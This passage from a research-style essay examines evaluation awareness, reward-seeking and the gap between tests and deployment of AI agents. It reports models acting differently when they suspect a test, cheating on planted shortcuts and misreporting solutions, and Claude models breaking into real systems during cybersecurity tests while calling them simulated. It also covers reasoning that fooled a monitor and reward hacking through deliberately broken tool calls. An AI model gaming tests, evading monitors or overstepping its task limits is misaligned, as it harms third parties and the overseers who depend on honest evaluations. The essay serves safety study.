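The o3 results are harder to fit with the prediction. The late versions represented a grader, and their behaviour changed when their beliefs about it changed. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's models. A monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping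 it earn reward.

Turner's description of the mechanism is consistent with this evidence, and the newer theories rely on it. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage. One such pattern is thinking about the grader. The CoinRun agent could not do this because it saw only the game, but a language model can, because it has read a great deal about how people train and grade language models. Turner's argument that reward need not become the aim still holds, but it no longer gives us much reason to be confident that reward won't become the aim.

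The experiments also leave open what a reward-seeker ultimately wants. It might value the grader's approval in itself, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both kinds of model would act alike for as long as a grader had power over them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a reason to expect the first kind. A model with a hidden long-term goal has to keep reasoning that high scores serve that goal, and it may lose that extra step if training never makes use of it. A researcher commenting on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is more cautious, saying of o3 that "we can't tell what it is". Some of the researcher's colleagues had read o3's reasoning and concluded that it only wanted a high score on the task in front of it, which they found less worrying.

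## How agents judge whether their surroundings are real

A model that seeks high scores has a reason to behave well only when it expects to be graded, so it matters whether it can recognise a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release.

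Simple arithmetic shows when this makes a test misleading. Suppose a model treats a share $p_T$ of its test runs as tests and mistakes a share $p_D$ of its real jobs for tests. It misbehaves at a rate of $b_T$ when it treats the situation as a test and $b_R$ when it treats it as real. Its misbehaviour rate in testing minus its rate in deployment is then

$$(p_T-p_D)\,(b_T-b_R)$$

A model might recognise 90% of tests and mistake 10% of real jobs for tests. If it misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 35% of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in 8% of tests and 32% of real jobs. This gap exists even if the tasks, tools and grader match the real job perfectly.

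The factor $p_T-p_D$ measures how well the model recognizes tests, and $b_T-b_R$ measures how far it acts on that recognition. If either is zero, the test predicts deployment correctly. $b_T$ can also be larger than $b_R$, because a model may take less care when it thinks it is in a test. Such a model looks worse in tests than in deployment, but it can do real damage whenever it mistakes deployment for a test.

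### What gives a test away

Several kinds of cue can reveal a test:

- *The subject.* Safety tests are full of situations that seldom come up in ordinary work. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a lot of autonomy.
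- *The people.* Language models often write the messages of the colleagues and customers in a test, and the messages can read that way.
- *The technical details.* A security certificate may have an odd date, or a reply may arrive faster than a real network could deliver it.
- *The task.* It may be impossible, or the answers may be in a conspicuous folder.
- *The wording.* Some prompts openly describe an exercise.

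These cues can mislead. In one incident described below, a model connected to the real internet decided it was in a replica, partly because some replies came back implausibly fast.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested is to look for remarks about testing in its output. In 2024 Anthropic reported that, during an information retrieval task, Claude 3 Opus had spontaneously reasoned that it might be in a test. Researchers can also show a model some transcripts and ask which come from tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with a systematic study of how models distinguish testing from deployment. It also cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests and often their exact purpose.

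Asking the question measures an ability, which a model may not use when nobody asks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from deployment. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation.)

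A model may also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this in six open-weight models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that, given a random test prompt and a random deployment prompt, it picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe can succeed by detecting a difference in format, so this doesn't prove that the distinction affects what the model does.

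UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of AI models before their release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. Without a comparable figure for real work, we can't tell how well it recognises tests. If it also considered this in 90% of real jobs, then seeing it do so would raise the probability that it was in a test from 50% to only about 52%.

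A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

### Recognition that changes behaviour

Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by telling it about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that contained a tempting shortcut, adding a line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

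The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. Across a wider set of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 misreported its solutions and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, so its low cheating rate on planted shortcuts probably makes it look more honest than it is.

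*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched.

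Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to the results, but telling them what it was for changed the results substantially, upwards if the stated purpose was correct and downwards if it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Hsu and Arnesen conclude that what a model thinks a test measures may matter more than whether it recognises the test. The benchmark line given to Fable 5.2 may have worked partly because it hinted that the test was about conduct, as well as revealing that there was a test.

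Anthropic's own measure covers both whether a model recognizes a test and whether it acts on that recognition. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. By this measure, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure would be evidence that $b_T$ and $b_R$ in the formula above differ, but it doesn't show which is larger.

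### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines them. The same outside company built all four tests. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computers.

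The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | As simulated |
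| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its target shut down | As part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and altered data at a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | As real, but part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated system after trying to give up the task | As part of the exercise |

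Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic concluded from this that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

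The explanation did not fit Opus 4.7, which wrote that it had found a real website with real users. Researchers stopped the transcript at various points and asked Opus 4.7 whether the company was real and whether it had permission to access the system. It said yes to the first question 89% of the time and to the second 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none.

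Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, so the researchers tested how well the evidence supported this. They showed each result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% of them that way during the incident. For the research model, the same comparison gave 66% and 31% for a period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

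Some of this difference is reasonable, because a model that has read that it has no internet access should start out doubting signs of a connection. But enough signs should overcome that doubt. If the model is at first 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each independent sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven signs make the real internet the more likely explanation. More signs don't help if the model assumes the simulation is a perfect replica, because a perfect replica would produce the same signs. The research model assumed something close to this. A model in that position needs a rule for acting safely while in doubt.

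Mythos 5's answers also depended on when and how researchers asked. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in as many as 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the software it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the model was reckless about harm, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

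Training may contribute to the bias. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" when in doubt will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or program was fake. It was right about that, but it was practising an excuse that becomes dangerous when the website or program is real.

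The excuse also worked on an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when Anthropic gave it the Mythos 5 transcript with the model's reasoning included, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

### What the edited transcripts show

To find out what the attacks depended on, the researchers returned to particular points in the transcripts, changed the text and let the models continue. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of all continuations, the same as without the added evidence. This suggests that it hadn't gone ahead only because it thought the target was fake.

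Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of continuations. The model stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded of the task's limits immediately before its next action, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The other models responded to different changes:

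- *Opus 4.7* interacted with the real company's systems in 69% of unedited continuations and 67% with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.
- *The research model* stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations from the point where it had originally stopped. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, it always stopped. Given explicit permission to end a broken task, it always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

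The explanation "it thought it was a simulation" covers at least two failures. Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission, while the research model needed a way out of an impossible task and a correct understanding of where it was. Mythos 5's doubt about the simulation did not change what it did.

The experiments provide less evidence about how often such attacks would start, because every continuation began from a transcript in which the model was already partway through its course of action. In the longer continuations, another Claude model invented the replies of the outside systems. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages, because language models graded the results. Its attempts to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity produced only weakly suggestive results.

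### An incident without the false statement

The prompts in those four tests contained a false statement about internet access, which could explain some of the confusion. In another incident in July, UK AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

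In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

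Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Anthropic regards the four incidents in its own tests as more severe cases of known problems.

### What the replication can predict

Anthropic also built a simulation of the July incidents in which the only solution to the exercise lay outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

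The comparison is good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, but weaker evidence of steady progress, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored only 21% and 22%. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs, so a fairly low rate in the replication does not guarantee that a model will behave safely on the real internet.

The percentages also don't estimate how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor adjusted the scenario to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, which was correct because the replication was a simulation.

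In their harmful runs, the newer models may have correctly recognised a simulation and would be more careful elsewhere, or they may also excuse harmful actions on the real internet by calling it a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. We can't tell which from the replication. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems safer after these incidents, although a harmless act in an obvious game will sometimes count against a model.

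Good behaviour in an evaluation is also ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Recognising an evaluation could make a model behave better or worse, since it has a reason to hold back if it thinks its conduct is being tested but a reason to attack if it thinks the scenario is a hacking exercise.

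Some direct evidence suggests that training can reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks that reward respecting limits, including impossible tasks where the right response is to stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the median score for biased reasoning was 4 for the released model and 2 for the version with more of this training. But that comparison also took place in simulated scenarios.

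### More realistic tests

Better-written characters and more convincing networks would make tests harder to recognise, but realism can conflict with containment. Sealing a network off makes a test safer but less like what an attacker would face. UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on that access and monitoring of tests as they run.

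Some improvements don't involve this trade-off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. If the model can get online after all, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think whatever it finds is fake. Testers should also check that a task is solvable. In a separate test that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

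Another approach is to train for *evaluation invariance*, which cheema defines as consistent behaviour whether or not a model believes it is in a test. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave as if the consequences may be real. In the formula, invariance would make $b_T$ equal to $b_R$, so recognising a test would no longer distort the result, and mistaking the world for a test would no longer make the model less careful. Invariance is difficult to check because researchers need examples of how the model behaves when it treats its surroundings as real. They can try to produce these with a convincing simulation or take them from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

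## Training and testing in the real world

The surest way to make a test realistic is to run it in the real world, and developers can train agents there too. The specified environment $\hat M$ is then the intended environment $M$, so there is no simulator error for a policy to exploit. But somebody still has to pick the tasks and decide what counts as success, and an agent's mistakes can now hurt people.

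### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend giving an agent one or a few long, messy tasks that would take a person days or weeks. The tasks usually involve live services or users. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a check that blocks automated visitors. Afterwards the researchers read the logs closely instead of averaging a score over many runs.

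They see these tests as complementing benchmarks, whose scores can be too high or too low for the reasons given earlier. Anyone who wants early warning of what agents will soon do cheaply needs to know the best an agent can do now with plenty of money and some help.

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in how the agent handled the certificates, privacy policy, compliance forms and review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on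 checking whether Apple had replied.

The logs showed two things that a pass or fail result would not have shown. The agent invented a phone number to fill in Apple's form. It also noticed how much its checks were costing and, without being asked, reorganised them, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple's approval was a lenient test, since the published app has a sound switch that does nothing.

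The researchers told the agent about the evaluation, reasoning that publishing an app proves the ability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. That reasoning holds for tests of ability but not of conduct. They also told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may be why it made up a number instead of asking for one.

A later test went worse for the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading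 the logs and reported in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The essay also acknowledges that the lead researchers are known for a particular position on AI automating AI research, so they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it.

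Results like these are weak statistical evidence. With 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, and two failures in two attempts rule out only rates above about 78%. Researchers would need about 95 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time. At $1,000 a run, that would cost about $190,000, although Kapoor and colleagues think a better setup could have cut the cost of the app test about tenfold.

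The runs are also hard to compare. Apple can change its review process, and an agent tested next year may find this year's logs online. Results can vary more between runs of one agent than between different agents, so Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend these tests for ranking models. The tests are better for showing that something is possible and for finding behaviour that nobody thought to score.

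### Staged release as a test

A company can get many more real trials by treating the release of a product as a test. It starts with few users and close supervision, then loosens the supervision if the results are good. In a year-long pilot in Utah that runs until October 2027, Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar plan that includes pass marks for Legion, whose AI renews existing prescriptions.

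| Doctors' role | Nolla | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Review each case before the prescription goes out | 100 patients | First 250 requests; must agree with over 98% |
| Review cases afterwards | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Next 1,000 requests; must agree with over 99% |
| Review a sample | Weekly | Monthly |

In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription. In later stages, the doctor finds the error only after the patient may have started taking the drug. Each reduction in oversight therefore exposes patients to more risk, but it also provides evidence about how the AI performs on its own.

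Legion's pass marks catch common errors well. If doctors' true rate of agreement with Legion's decisions were 97%, Legion would have about a 13% chance of passing the first 250 requests and almost no chance of passing the next 1,000. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. A rate of 96% would fail Legion's test, although doctors can reasonably disagree more about a new treatment than about a renewal.

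Rare errors are much harder to catch than common ones. If doctors find no dangerous prescription among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as one in 170. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among those 500. A test would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

Agreement with a doctor is also a proxy for the patient's health. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The board warned that patients who keep getting refills without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. A doctor reviewing a single refill request might see nothing wrong with it. The board also objected that the state had not consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according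 to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objects to the staged design because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". The design is meant to do this, so the disagreement is about how much evidence should come first. AI also changes quickly, so a company might replace its model halfway through the year, and the earlier patients would then have tested a different system.

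### Training on live use

Real users can supply rewards as well as test results. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer models partly on what its customers do, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' work with the current version.
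2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its benchmarks to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues say that these environments reproduce the computer well, but that the person directing the model is much harder to simulate. Training on interactions with real users avoids this problem, though Cursor still relies on benchmarks to catch bad updates before they reach customers.

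The measured gains were small. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. These are also short-term signals, since an edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

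Cursor initially discarded attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to exploit the reward by making broken calls when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. A model that succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100 averages 0.2. If it makes broken calls on 30 of the 40 tasks it would fail, only 70 attempts count and its average rises to 0.71, but it solves no more tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

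Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get work done will object. But users can only object to failures they see. If the model writes code that works today but has a security hole, the user is satisfied and the reward is high.

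Live training removes the event error, one of the two errors that make up the gap, because $\hat M=M$, but it leaves the scoring error. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for agents that defend computer networks in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Training on a real network, with real users and attackers, would remove what they call the virtualisation gap. It would leave the modelling gap, which comes from how designers turn the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. In one typical scheme, the agent loses 2 points when an attacker takes over a machine, loses 1 for restoring a machine and gains 0.1 for leaving things alone. If those numbers apply to every machine, the agent will treat a spare laptop and the payroll server as equally important, even when it trains on the real network.

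### The argument for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious case for training AI systems in the real world. They argue that these systems have nearly used up the human data that could still improve them, and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people know. Human ratings have a similar limit when raters judge actions before seeing the consequences, because an agent can't discover strategies that its raters underestimate.

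Their alternative is an agent that learns continuously over months or years from *grounded rewards*, which are signals produced by the environment. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from whether the person who ate the cake liked it, rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and a health assistant from heart rate and sleep.

A grounded reward is a real measurement, but it can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a tutor can raise exam results by drilling past papers. To address this, Silver and Sutton propose a learned reward function that combines signals according to the user's goal, then changes in response to the user's satisfaction. They compare it to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody exploits them. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

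Cursor's experience supports part of this, since its developers noticed two faulty rewards and corrected them. Correction works when people notice the harm in time and can undo it. A user's reported satisfaction is itself a proxy, which an agent could raise by flattering the user.

Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof avoids the difficulty of matching training to the real world, because in formal mathematics the checker is the intended environment and its verdict on a proof is the one that matters. Medicine and teaching have no equivalent checker. Silver and Sutton also keep a role for simulators. Their agents would use world models to plan, and an agent looking for a stronger material might get its reward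 from a materials simulator.

Real experience is also slow and expensive. Cursor's users respond to most edits within an hour, so at five hours per cycle, Cursor could update its model about 1,750 times a year. A company that had to wait a month to see whether a patient's skin had improved could update its model 12 times. Silver and Sutton see this slowness as partly a safety benefit, because it naturally limits how fast AI can improve itself. That limit wouldn't apply to skills that an agent can learn entirely in software.

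An agent that explores by randomly changing its current policy can waste most of its trials. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that in some problems such an agent needs exponentially more real-world experience than one that first learns to explore in an imperfect simulator.

Safety is one of the usual reasons for using a simulator, and it is also a reason against letting systems learn in public. Bystanders, unlike customers, often can't agree to take part in an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project called AI Village, in which agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

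An agent can't learn from events it never encounters. A network may go years without a serious attack, and a hospital shouldn't let its AI cause a fatal drug interaction to learn about it.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A developer who can afford only a few real trials can use them to correct a much larger number of simulated ones. The method requires *paired runs*, in which the same policy attempts the same task from the same starting conditions in the simulator and in reality. Let $x_i$ be the simulated score and $y_i$ the real score in pair $i$. With $n$ pairs and $N$ other simulated runs, the corrected estimate is

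$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)$$

The estimate is the simulated average minus the simulator's average error on the paired tasks. If the paired tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, and the $N$ simulated runs cover the same mix of tasks, the estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the simulator is.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs, and its developers also make 100 paired runs:

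| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 72 | 10 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 17 |

On these 100 tasks, the robot succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and 73% in reality, so the simulator overestimates its success rate by 9 points. On the full set, the robot succeeds 80% of the time in simulation, so the corrected estimate is $80-9=71\%$. This is lower than the 73% from the real runs alone because the 100 tasks happened to be slightly easy, as shown by the robot's higher success rate on them in simulation.

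The correction also makes the estimate more precise. Write $\sigma_x$ for the standard deviation of the simulated scores and $\sigma_d$ for that of the differences $x_i-y_i$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_x^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}}$$

which here is 3.2 percentage points. The 100 real runs alone would give 4.4 points, and the developers would need about 190 of them to match the corrected estimate.

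The gain depends on how well each task's simulated result predicts its real one. If the two were unrelated, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the developers would do better to ignore the simulator. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial would add little precision, because they barely predicted which cases real people found hard.

The correction applies only to the policy in the paired runs. Suppose the developers keep training the robot in the simulator until it succeeds 95% of the time there. Subtracting the old error of 9 points predicts 86% in reality. But if only 5 of the 15 new points are real improvement, and the other 10 come from exploiting a flaw in the simulated friction, the real success rate is 76%. The error has grown from 9 points to 19 because training favoured behaviour that works better in the simulator than in reality. Subtracting the same 9 points from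 every candidate policy wouldn't have prevented this, since it leaves their ranking unchanged.

The developers therefore need new paired runs after each substantial round of training. If they use those runs to choose among many candidates, the optimizer's curse applies again, and they need another set of paired runs to estimate the chosen candidate's true performance. A set of 100 real trials will almost never include a failure that happens once in 10,000, so developers can't use it to correct the simulator's errors about the rarest accidents.
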